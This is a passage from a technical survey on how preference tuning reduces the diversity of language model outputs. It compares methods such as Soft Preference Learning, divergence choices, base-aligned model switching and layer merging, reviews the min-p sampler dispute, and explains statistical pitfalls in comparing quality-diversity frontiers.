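Slocum and colleagues trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted rewards differ by log(0.8/0.2). The tilted optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), so the ratio between the two answers becomes

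$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference model assigns the answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the ratio is 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one, so the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1, so typical settings make the ratio at least this large.

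This may be harmless if the 20% were careless, since the policy then removes errors as a majority vote would. Raters disagree on 37% of pairs in the data that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that is probably noise. But it matters if the disagreement is real, or if the raters hardly cared which of two synonyms a sentence contained.

### Soft Preference Learning

As an earlier formula showed, KL is how unusual a policy's answers are for the reference model (the cross-entropy) minus the policy's own entropy. The usual objective gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the entropy its own weight, α:

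$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. The optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha} = \big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]^{\beta/\alpha}$$

The expression in square brackets is the usual optimum, so α/β acts as a sequence-level temperature on it. When α = β, the method reduces to standard DPO. SPL trains on preference pairs, as DPO does, and weights the trained model's log ratio by α and the reference model's by β.

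With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the answer that 20% of raters prefer gets these shares:

| α/β | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |

The policy matches the raters only at α = 1. Slocum and colleagues report that SPL works best between the usual setting and α = 1, because quality falls when α is high. An SPL model that performs well may therefore still be far from representing minority views in proportion.

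For the main comparison, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, with β = 0.1 throughout. They trained eight SPL models with α/β from 1 to 11, and sampled one DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5, beyond which its answers were nearly always incoherent. They also sampled the DPO model at temperatures up to 4 with min-p, up to 1.7 with top-p and up to 2.5 with top-k. To measure diversity, they generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at each setting.

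Pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures gave nine plots. SPL's curve was ahead of plain temperature sampling on all nine and ahead of every sampler on six. On the other three, at least one sampler did at least as well as SPL without extra training.

The nine plots are not independent tests. Of the three quality measures, one is cross-entropy under the reference model, which is also a term in SPL's objective, and another is the score of a reward model trained on the same preference dataset. The third, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, is the most independent.

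The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, DPO with a larger β. In the two-answer example, DPO with β = 0.2 gives exactly the same policy as SPL with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. They differ only when the reference model prefers one answer, because SPL weakens that preference and DPO keeps it. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β lowered per-input diversity in PPO, so this baseline might have done badly, but it would have shown whether separating the two terms is what helps.

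SPL models wrote mostly intelligible text even at α/β = 11, although an exact sequence-level temperature of 11 would give a great deal of probability to garbled answers, which vastly outnumber good ones. This is probably because training only compares one real answer with another, which doesn't directly make garbled text more probable. If so, SPL's advantage comes partly from not reaching its theoretical optimum.

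### The results on mathematics

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on a broader preference dataset and gave them 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. They sorted the GSM8K problems by how many attempts another model needed, with "hard" meaning more than 64. The table gives the share of problems solved at least once:

| Model | GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts |
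|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 1 | 1.4% | 48.8% | 85.3% | 28.0% |
| DPO, T = 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 80.2% | 30.6% |
| DPO, T = 1.2 | 0.6% | 21.7% | 63.9% | 21.3% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 81.1% | 29.2% |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 0.9% | 43.1% | 74.4% | 31.9% |

On hard GSM8K problems, the better SPL model solved 10 percentage points more than ordinary DPO, but only 4 more than DPO at a temperature of 1.1. Raising the temperature alone therefore gave more than half of the apparent benefit. SPL needed 106 attempts to match the result that DPO reached with 128 at the higher temperature.

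Even the 4-point lead is uncertain. The researchers sampled 200 problems from each dataset, so each of these percentages has a standard error of at least 3.5 points. Testing the models on the same problems makes the estimated difference somewhat more precise. DPO's score also drops from 54% to 22% as the temperature rises from 1.1 to 1.2, so its true peak could easily be at an untested temperature, such as 1.05.

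SPL's best setting also changes with the dataset. At α/β = 1.2, it does best on MATH but worse than ordinary DPO on hard GSM8K problems. On medium problems, ordinary DPO does best. When the researchers added min-p to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems. SPL is clearly more robust than plain temperature at high diversity, but the evidence that it beats a well-chosen sampler is much weaker.

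Slocum and colleagues also found that raising α/β made models' confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate. The answers to these questions are only one token long, so raising the DPO model's temperature would probably have worked too.

### Changing the divergence

One can replace KL instead of reweighting its parts. An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging some function f of the ratio between their probabilities. Forward and reverse KL are both f-divergences, and so is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adds up the KL of each distribution from the average of the two.

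*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to match a target distribution, such as the tilted optimal policy. Its method, f-DPG, works with any f-divergence. All of these divergences have the same optimum if the network can represent the target, because each is zero only when the model equals the target. But a network may be unable to represent the target, and then the choice of divergence determines which errors it makes. For example, forward KL penalizes a model far more heavily than reverse KL does for missing answers that the target includes.

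The researchers tested four divergences on 13 tasks, which included reducing gender bias and writing code that compiles. Reverse KL gave high alignment and low diversity, forward KL gave the opposite, and Jensen–Shannon fell between them. Jensen–Shannon often beat forward KL by a wide margin, sometimes even when the researchers measured success by forward KL from the target.

A temperature sweep of each model would show whether the divergences give different curves or just different points on the same one.

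A related method, f-DPO, changes the divergence in the penalty instead, which changes the target. Slocum and colleagues included it as an extra baseline, with seven settings from reverse KL to forward KL. Settings beyond forward KL produced incoherent answers.

### Is the direction of KL to blame?

Reverse KL has a reputation for making models settle on a few answers. In 2025 GX-Chen and colleagues began a dispute over whether its direction is really the cause. The alternative suspect is a small β, and the two-answer example allows a direct check. If one puts reverse or forward KL in the penalty and solves for the optimum, the answer that 20% of raters prefer gets these shares:

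| Penalty | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 20% | 0.0001% | Almost 0 |
| Forward KL | 24% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

When β is small, forward KL preserves far more of the minority answer's share than reverse KL does, but that share shrinks under either penalty as β falls. At β = 1, the choice between them makes little difference.

Tasks with a checkable answer are different, because every correct answer earns the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, at any β, the tilted policy keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model does. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference model with the wrong answers removed. In theory, neither reverse KL nor a small β should therefore reduce variety among correct answers.

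Dymetman, who also co-wrote the f-DPG paper, argues that collapse arises when the network can't represent this ideal policy. It is much easier for a network to put nearly all the probability on one correct answer than to spread it over all the correct answers in the right proportions. When β is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety, so training favours the easier solution.

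A toy model illustrates the argument. It generates sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so the last symbol can't depend directly on the first. With a reverse KL penalty and β = 0.2, the policy put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

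The direction of KL still matters in this model. The same kind of policy, fitted to the ideal one by forward KL, kept much more variety, but it avoided collapse by hardly improving on the reference model (39% of its sequences were valid, compared with 35%). Dymetman also found that a policy with full memory, which could represent the ideal exactly, still collapsed when β was small, because the early steps of training pushed it towards a few valid sequences.

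The toy model supports the view that β, the direction of KL, the limits of the network and the path of training can all affect variety. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, and a toy model with 27 sequences can't show how much each factor matters in a real language model. A paper that changes the direction of KL should therefore vary β as well, or readers can't tell which of the two produced the extra variety.

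### Switching between the base and aligned models

Base-Aligned Model Collaboration (BACo), which Wang and colleagues first released in November 2025, needs no training. It runs a base model and its aligned version side by side and chooses which one writes each word. In the best version, the aligned model writes whenever it would produce punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes if the probability of its most likely token is below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are reasonable. Raising the threshold gives the base model more of the text to write, so testing a range of thresholds produces a curve of quality against diversity.

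Wang and colleagues compared BACo with temperature sweeps of both models and with several other methods, including Nudging, in which the aligned model inserts occasional tokens into the base model's text. They gave each method two scores and averaged each score over all their pairs of measures. The first score, coverage, is a form of hypervolume calculated for the method's curve. The second is the method's share of the frontier that all the methods form together.

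| Method | Coverage | Share of frontier | Share, wording measures | Share, meaning measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature sweep | 0.098 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Aligned model, temperature sweep | 0.186 | 39.0% | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.261 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| BACo, best version | 0.403 | 32.7% | 24.9% | 40.5% |

BACo has by far the best coverage, but the aligned model sampled at different temperatures makes up more of the overall frontier. The aligned model's lead comes from the measures of diversity in wording. Wang and colleagues attribute it to long, low-quality text at high temperatures, which inflates those scores. BACo is ahead on diversity in meaning, so it passes the test for the kind of variety most users would want.

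Switching between the models seems to matter more than the rule for switching. On the NoveltyBench prompts, the aligned model's temperature sweep had a coverage of 0.200. Choosing between the models at random raised it to 0.451, and the best rule raised it to 0.474. Wang and colleagues say that random switching adds mostly superficial variety, but its average coverage on the meaning measures was 0.409, higher than that of two of their simpler rules (0.397 and 0.382). On one of those measures, however, it contributed nothing to the frontier.

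Two further checks support BACo. The first used a 70-billion-parameter model, with BACo's threshold set so that its average reward matched that of min-p sampling. In a test of how similar repeated answers were, 15% of BACo's results fell in the genuinely diverse range, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p. In the second check, four human experts compared BACo with the aligned model at nearly equal reward-model scores. They judged BACo's answers more diverse on 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of prompts from real conversations, and rated their quality higher on both sets.

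BACo has practical drawbacks that raising the aligned model's temperature doesn't. It needs both the base and aligned models in memory, and at high thresholds it tends to end answers too early because either model can end them.

### Merging the models' layers

Merging two models into one avoids having to run both. In October 2026, Sumita and colleagues combined the first i layers of an aligned model with the remaining layers of its base model. Each value of i gives a different merged model. They guessed that early layers mainly affect variety of wording and later layers variety of meaning, so a merged model should keep the base model's range of meanings.

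The table gives the hypervolumes, in thousandths, for the mergers (all sampled at a temperature of 1) and for temperature sweeps of the two original models:

| Model and task | Diversity | Merged | Base, temperature sweep | Aligned, temperature sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, translation | Wording | 43.80 | 11.89 | 15.98 |
| LLaMA 2, summarisation | Wording | 25.99 | 2.16 | 9.64 |
| LLaMA 2, translation | Meaning | 17.61 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
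| LLaMA 2, summarisation | Meaning | 10.34 | 2.83 | 3.34 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | Wording | 5.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, summarisation | Wording | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, translation | Meaning | 11.53 | 11.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5, summarisation | Meaning | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

For LLaMA 2, merging clearly did better than raising the temperature on both tasks and both kinds of diversity. For Qwen 2.5, it did no better on diversity of meaning than a temperature sweep of the base model. Merging's lead over the aligned Qwen model is hard to trust, both because of the problem with the reference point described earlier and because the researchers gave every model plain-text prompts without the chat formatting used in training aligned models. They suggest this is why aligned Qwen produced worse translations and summaries than its own base model. A comparison with an aligned model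 at a higher temperature should use that model's normal prompt format.

The choice of tasks is another limitation. Sumita and colleagues measured diversity on stories and dialogue too, but measured its trade-off with quality only on translation and summarisation, where users have the least need for variety. They avoided scoring the quality of stories because a good story needn't resemble the one human example in the dataset.

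Reversing the layer order gave some support to their guess about depth. With the base model's layers first, LLaMA 2 mergers had less varied wording at 27 to 30 of the 31 values of i, depending on the task. The researchers also warn that a merger may lose some of the aligned model's safety training, because its later layers come from the base model. Neither axis would show that loss.

### Equal entropy, different text

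Even if raising the temperature makes a model exactly as varied as some target, its text may not resemble the target. Wu and Farnia tested this in September 2026 in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, using models whose pretraining data is public. They gave each model the first few tokens of passages from its training data and compared its continuations with the real ones. They measured variety with a relative of the Vendi score that discounts variety due to the prompts. On 20,000 samples, the real continuations scored 339, while those of the language model OLMo scored 297 at its ordinary temperature. Pretrained models are therefore less varied than their data even before preference training.

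At a temperature of about 1.9, OLMo's entropy roughly matched that of the data. But only 93% of its probability fell on continuations within the range of the real ones, so the extra variety came partly from continuations that the data doesn't contain. OLMo's text was also harder for a separate language model to predict than real text, with an average loss of 4.94 compared with 4.68.

Wu and Farnia's own method generates ten continuations for each prompt and gives more weight to the underused ones, while staying close to the original model. For example, the original model completed a sentence about a vibrant city in northern America with "Toronto" in 20.6% of samples and "Miami" in 1.8%. Reweighting changed these shares to 17.7% and 4.6%. The method kept 98% of the probability within the range of real continuations, but its loss was 3.71.

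Wu and Farnia count a lower loss as better. If the aim is to match the data, however, the reweighted text is too predictable, because its loss of 3.71 is below the data's 4.68. The high-temperature model's loss of 4.94 is closer. Neither method reproduced the data's distribution.

The same caution applies when researchers raise an aligned model's temperature until its entropy equals that of its base model. The two models' answers are then equally varied by that measure, but the aligned model may still leave out answers that the base model often gave and make errors that the base model rarely made. Researchers can check this by comparing how often each model gives particular kinds of answer, such as how often it suggests each destination when asked about a holiday.

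## Allowing for unequal tuning and chance

Because a frontier keeps the results that happened to come out high, a method can lead one simply because its developers tried more settings.

### How extra runs inflate a result

Suppose one method is run 5 times and another 50 times, every setting of both has the same true quality, and measured scores are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the 5 scores is 1.16 points above the true value and the highest of the 50 is 2.25 points above it, so the method with 50 runs looks 1.09 points better. It also has the top score 91% of the time, because it has 50 of the 55 runs.

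Adding a second axis doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If chance affects the two axes independently, the combined frontier contains 4.6 results on average, 4.2 of them from the method with 50 runs.

In practice, some settings really are better than others. Suppose that true quality also varies between settings, again with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best runs then score as follows, measured from the average setting:

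| | Best of 5 | Best of 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the original test | 1.64 | 3.18 | 1.54 |
| Average score in a fresh test | 0.82 | 1.59 | 0.77 |

Half the gap is luck, which a fresh test of the two chosen settings removes. The other half is a real difference between those settings, but it comes from one method's longer search. The other method would probably have matched it with 50 runs, so removing this half requires giving both methods the same number of runs.

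### The claims for min-p

A dispute over min-p, a sampler that drops every token far less likely than the most likely one, shows both problems. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) claimed that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, Mistral-7B solved 18.4% of problems with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. The paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

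Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch re-examined the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (June 2025) and concluded that it didn't support the claims. They began with a study in which people rated stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. The participants had rated stories from three samplers, but the original paper reported only the scores for min-p and top-p. It left out those for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of all the scores collected.

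The paper had also pooled every condition into a single test, which can show that min-p scored higher on average but not that it did so consistently. Half the conditions set top-p to 0.1, which leaves so few tokens that the stories come out nearly alike. Top-p's diversity scores in those conditions were around 2, compared with 6 to 8 for min-p, and they pulled down top-p's overall average.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested only the other half, where top-p was 0.9. They compared min-p with two other samplers on two scores at three temperatures, which gave 12 comparisons. Min-p's lead was significant at the 5% level in 5 of them. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only 1 was still significant, min-p's lead over plain sampling in quality at temperature 3.

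This doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, although these share participants and stories, so they are not independent. But the participants all rated the same three stories per condition, and another three might have scored differently. Plain sampling gives an idea of how much scores can vary with no change in method. It has no truncation setting, so the study in effect measured it twice at each temperature. At temperature 1, its two diversity scores were 7.08 and 7.66, a difference of 0.58. Only two of min-p's 12 leads were larger than that.

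### A winning score that fell on a second run

The paper also used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each sampler's stories with stories from plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these tests covered about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling.

The full results, which Nguyen and colleagues later published, include what appears to be a second run of the winning setting with a different random seed:

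| Setting | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.1, temperature 1.5 | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| The same, second seed | 52.9% | 53.8% |
| Best top-p setting | 51.3% | 54.7% |

The paper's main table reports the 56.5%. With the second seed, min-p's length-controlled win rate was below that of the best top-p setting. A drop of this size is unsurprising given each figure's margin of error of about 3.7 points, and is expected after picking the highest of many scores.

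### The equal-budget comparison

To separate the effect of the sampler from that of the hyperparameter search, Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on GSM8K. They tested nine models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, with four samplers and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. Top-k, top-p and min-p each had six further settings, so each had 186 combinations, while plain sampling had 31. The tests took about 6,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

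Their first analysis estimates how good a result a developer could expect after trying N settings:

1. Average each combination's accuracy over three sampling seeds.
2. Pick N of a sampler's combinations at random and record the highest accuracy among them.
3. Repeat this 150 times and average the recorded values.
4. Do the same for every N from 1 to 100, and plot one curve per sampler.

If a sampler had three combinations with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, the expected best of two would be 66.7%, because two of the three possible pairs have a best of 70% and the third has a best of 60%. Comparing samplers at the same N removes the advantage of a longer search.

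Min-p's advantage disappeared. Schaeffer (2025) reports, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other 3. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the test used a prompt format meant only for Llama models, although that format came from their own published notebook. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

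A second analysis picked N combinations for every sampler and subtracted the best score among the other samplers from min-p's best score. This is less fair to min-p because it compares the best of N tries with the best of up to 3N. If all four samplers were identical and their scores normally distributed, min-p would trail by about half a standard deviation on average at N = 10, so a small deficit here is not evidence against min-p.

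Trying the same number of settings for each method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since one sampler's grid may contain more sensible values than another's. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, point out that nobody has shown that grid size is the right quantity to match. For training methods, where one run can take far more computation than another, it may be fairer to match total computing time. Either way, a paper should report how many runs each method had, including discarded ones.

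The sweep also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't directly test the claim about the trade-off with diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had tested that claim by plotting accuracy against the diversity of correct answers on GSM8K, with 20 settings each for min-p and top-p, and min-p had the better frontier. However, Troshin and colleagues made similar plots for another model on three mathematics tasks and found that the standard samplers, including min-p and top-p, mostly followed the same curve. The evidence that min-p offers a better trade-off is mixed, and much weaker than the original paper suggested.

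### A lead where every score is low

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study. They said that the software in the first study had applied temperature after truncation, which weakens the effect of truncation, and that participants had given incoherent text high marks. The second study used different software, full-length stories and instructions to penalize incoherence. The order of temperature and truncation can't explain the whole change in scores, because plain sampling doesn't use truncation and its quality score at a temperature of 2 still fell from about 7.8 in the first study to about 1.2 in the second.

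These are some of the new scores:

| Sampler | Temperature | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 7.43 | 6.70 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 7.37 | 6.97 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 2 | 7.50 | 7.10 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 3 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 3 | 5.80 | 5.90 |

At a temperature of 3, min-p leads top-p by more than four points on both scores, which Nguyen and colleagues present as confirmation of its main advantage. But plain sampling at a temperature of 1 is better on both scores than min-p at 3, so nobody who can choose the temperature would use min-p at 3. This setting appears as a large win for min-p in a table that compares samplers temperature by temperature, but it would be left off a frontier because it is dominated. When each sampler is run at a good temperature, the differences are smaller than the standard errors.

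A high temperature would still be worthwhile if it gave more diversity than any low one. Whether one did in the new study depends on one disputed score. For min-p at 0.05 and a temperature of 2, the paper reports a diversity score of 7.80, the highest in the study, and a quality score of 6.03. Schaeffer and colleagues say the published data give a diversity score of 5.80, which would leave this setting dominated too. Even a score of 7.80 would be weak evidence about per-input diversity, since participants read only one story per setting.

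The revised min-p paper includes the missing scores and omits the earlier claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, but its conclusion is unchanged. Schaeffer objects that the paper was changed substantially after peer review had ended, and calls the public note about the changes incomplete.

Later work partly supports both sides. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Six lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on the multiple-choice questions between 0.7 and 1.3. La Rosa tried truncation on four of these six, and every truncation sampler recovered some of the loss at 1.3. On six models that had held their accuracy, no truncation sampler clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Truncation recovers accuracy at high temperatures, but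 so does lowering the temperature. La Rosa didn't measure diversity, which is the usual reason for raising the temperature. Papers on newer samplers still make similar claims. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), for example, stresses robustness at extreme temperatures.

### Tuning first, testing afterwards

Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another guards against luck with the prompts, but a lucky training run may do well on both sets. For trained models, one should therefore also retrain at the chosen settings with new random seeds.

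The final comparison should use the same prompts for every method and analyse the difference in scores on each prompt. Hard prompts lower every method's score, and taking differences cancels much of this shared variation. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 40 points across 500 prompts, and a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the mean difference is 2.5 points if we ignore the pairing and 1.1 if we use it. A paired bootstrap uses the pairing by resampling the prompts and applying the same resample to both methods. All the answers to a prompt have to stay together in the resampling, because sixteen answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of sixteen prompts.

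Even paired tests need a lot of data to detect small differences. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy between two samplers takes about 15,000 to 24,000 prompts with one answer each. They reduce the data needed by making both samplers write identical text until one picks a token that the other excludes. In most of their tests, this cut the variance by a further factor of 1.2 to 3.8. On GSM8K, about 8 answers per prompt would then be enough. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it would take about 210 answers per prompt, and possibly no number would be enough. The technique works only for samplers applied to the same model, so it can't help compare DPO with PPO.

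### Several seeds

More prompts can't make up for a single training run. If a method's average score varies by σ between training seeds, and the choice of prompts adds a standard error of s, then with m seeds the total standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + s^2}$$

With σ = 2 points and s = 1, a single run has a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce this only to 2.0, while five seeds would reduce it to 1.3, provided they are training seeds. The three seeds in the GSM8K sweep changed only which tokens were sampled, which was appropriate because the sweep didn't compare training methods.

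### Correcting for many comparisons

If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 46%. Bonferroni's correction controls this but is stricter than necessary. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The smallest p-value for min-p's ratings was 0.001, which passes. The next was 0.006, which fails because it is above 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. Both corrections therefore leave one significant result.

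The right test depends on the claim. A claim that a method is better in at least one condition needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra condition adds another chance of a false positive. For a claim that it is better in every condition, all the tests must be significant, so it is enough to check the largest p-value without a correction. The largest p-value for min-p was 0.378.

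Researchers who find no difference should also state how large a difference they could have missed. In La Rosa's 96 comparisons on the six steadier models at 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain from truncation was 3.3 points. By resampling all the comparisons together, La Rosa put an upper 95% bound of 9.0 points on the largest true gain. With only 50 questions per task, La Rosa can't rule out a gain that many users would care about.

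### Uncertainty on the curve

Error bars on single points don't show how far a whole curve might move, and vertical bars leave out the error in KL or diversity. One can draw a band around the gap between two curves instead:

1. Fix the settings, chosen beforehand on the tuning prompts.
2. Draw test prompts with replacement, the same ones for both methods, and draw each method's training runs with replacement.
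3. Recalculate both coordinates of every point and redraw the curves.
4. Record the gap between the curves at several fixed levels of KL or diversity.
5. Repeat a few thousand times, and plot the middle 95% of the gaps at each level.

If the band stays above zero at every level, the evidence supports a lead across the whole range. Claiming a lead at a level picked after looking at the plot requires a wider band that accounts for the search across levels. The first step matters because choosing the best settings again in each resample would not remove the bias. The best score in a resample is, on average, at least as high as the best score in the original data.

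With only three to five training runs, this band will be too narrow, because resampling understates the standard error by about 18% on average for three runs and about 11% for five. The plot should therefore show each run as well.

### What a bootstrap over prompts leaves out

A bootstrap that resamples only prompts measures how much the results depend on which prompts the researchers used. It treats everything else as fixed, including the training seed, the preference data, the reward model and the judge. If the judge favours one method's style, it will do so in every resample, so the confidence interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. The bootstrap in the layer-merging study has this limitation.

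The same is true of any choice that affects all prompts at once. Changing the prompt format put min-p ahead on two Gemma models. In the min-p team's second study, which used new software, stories and instructions, one rating fell from nearly 8 to about 1. Researchers can find such effects only by repeating the comparison with a different format, judge or program.

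## What a finished frontier can and cannot show

Even with equal tuning and honest error bars, a frontier supports only some of the conclusions that readers draw from it.

The safest conclusion from a finished frontier is that one tested setting is worse than another on both reward and diversity, provided the gap is larger than luck and selection could explain. This conclusion applies only to the setting, because the same method may have other results on the frontier.

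Readers can also estimate how much diversity is lost for each extra point of reward. If one model gains 4 in reward at 2 nats and the next gains 6 at 4 nats, each extra point of reward adds 1 nat between the two models. The estimate depends on the measures used. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, prompted GPT-4o in several ways to give more varied answers. More variety appeared to lower quality substantially when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, but hardly at all when they used judges and checklists suited to each type of task. The second result may be too favourable, because their best prompts asked for the same kinds of variety that the judges counted, and a five-point quality scale can hide small losses.

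A plot can show where two curves cross if both methods have results on both sides of the crossing. The exact position is often uncertain. If the reward gap between the curves changes by only 0.1 per nat, an error of 0.2 in the gap moves the crossing by 2 nats.

### Choosing a point on the curve

The best point on a frontier depends on how people will use the answers. Suppose one model always writes the same draft, with a quality of 7, and another writes varied drafts with an average quality of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. The first model is better for someone who reads a single draft, but the second is better for someone who reads ten and keeps the best, because the best of ten will average about 7.5 if quality is normally distributed.

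Translation, like summarisation, is usually closer to the single draft, because the reader wants one accurate version. Story writing is more like the ten drafts, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) calls predictable or repetitive output the main failure in creative work. But the task's name alone isn't enough to tell how much variety is needed. Zhang and colleagues mention the 2020 Duolingo Shared Task, a competition in which systems had to produce several correct translations of each sentence.

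### What an average over prompts hides

Most plots average diversity over all prompts, so very different models can share a point. Suppose that half the prompts are factual questions with one right answer and half are requests for stories. The table shows how many different answers three invented models give in ten attempts:

| Model | Factual questions | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |
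| F | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| G | 9 | 1 | 5 |

F varies where variety helps. G gives nine answers to a question that has one, and then tells everyone the same story.

Real models are uneven too. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, grouped answers to factual questions by shared word pairs. Ten answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B formed 3.58 groups on average, but on 28.5% of questions all ten fell into one group, so the other questions averaged about 4.6. The base model gave a single group on only 1% of questions. Raising the temperature doesn't necessarily make answers to repetitive prompts more varied. In a larger test, 38% of questions still had a single group at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 62% at 0.3.

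Prompts of the same type can also differ in how varied the responses are. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand examples and asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. The most common image made up 48% of the metaphors for time (a river) but 13% of those for hope (a window). When they compared released models at successive stages of training, the same prompts tended to stay repetitive throughout, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99. The choice of prompts alone can therefore change a model's average diversity considerably.

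Some of the similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for using answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline, a baseline that makes almost any set of answers look uniform. Some excess similarity remained under the paper's stricter baseline. People's answers to the same prompt are another useful baseline, and Zhang and colleagues collected eight for each of 100 prompts.

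A comparison should show a separate curve for each type of task, along with the share of prompts on which each model gives only one distinct answer. It should also show the difference between methods on each prompt. Separate curves need more data, because splitting 500 prompts equally among eight tasks leaves about 62 for each and makes the standard errors about 2.8 times as large.

### Mixing two models

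Splitting the prompts at random between two models, as described earlier, gives results midway between theirs. Choosing between the models at random for each answer can do better. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this a mixture policy. If the developer uses π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, the average reward is exactly the weighted average of the two models' rewards. The KL is at most the weighted average, because KL is convex:

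$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\lambda\pi_1+(1-\lambda)\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\ \le\ \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the three-answer example, the model that always answers A has a drift of 0.51 and the model that always answers C has a drift of 2.30. Their average drift is 1.41, but an equal mixture of the two has a drift of 0.71. An equal mixture of two models can have a drift at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, below their average. The reduction is that large only when the two models never give the same answer, as in this example.

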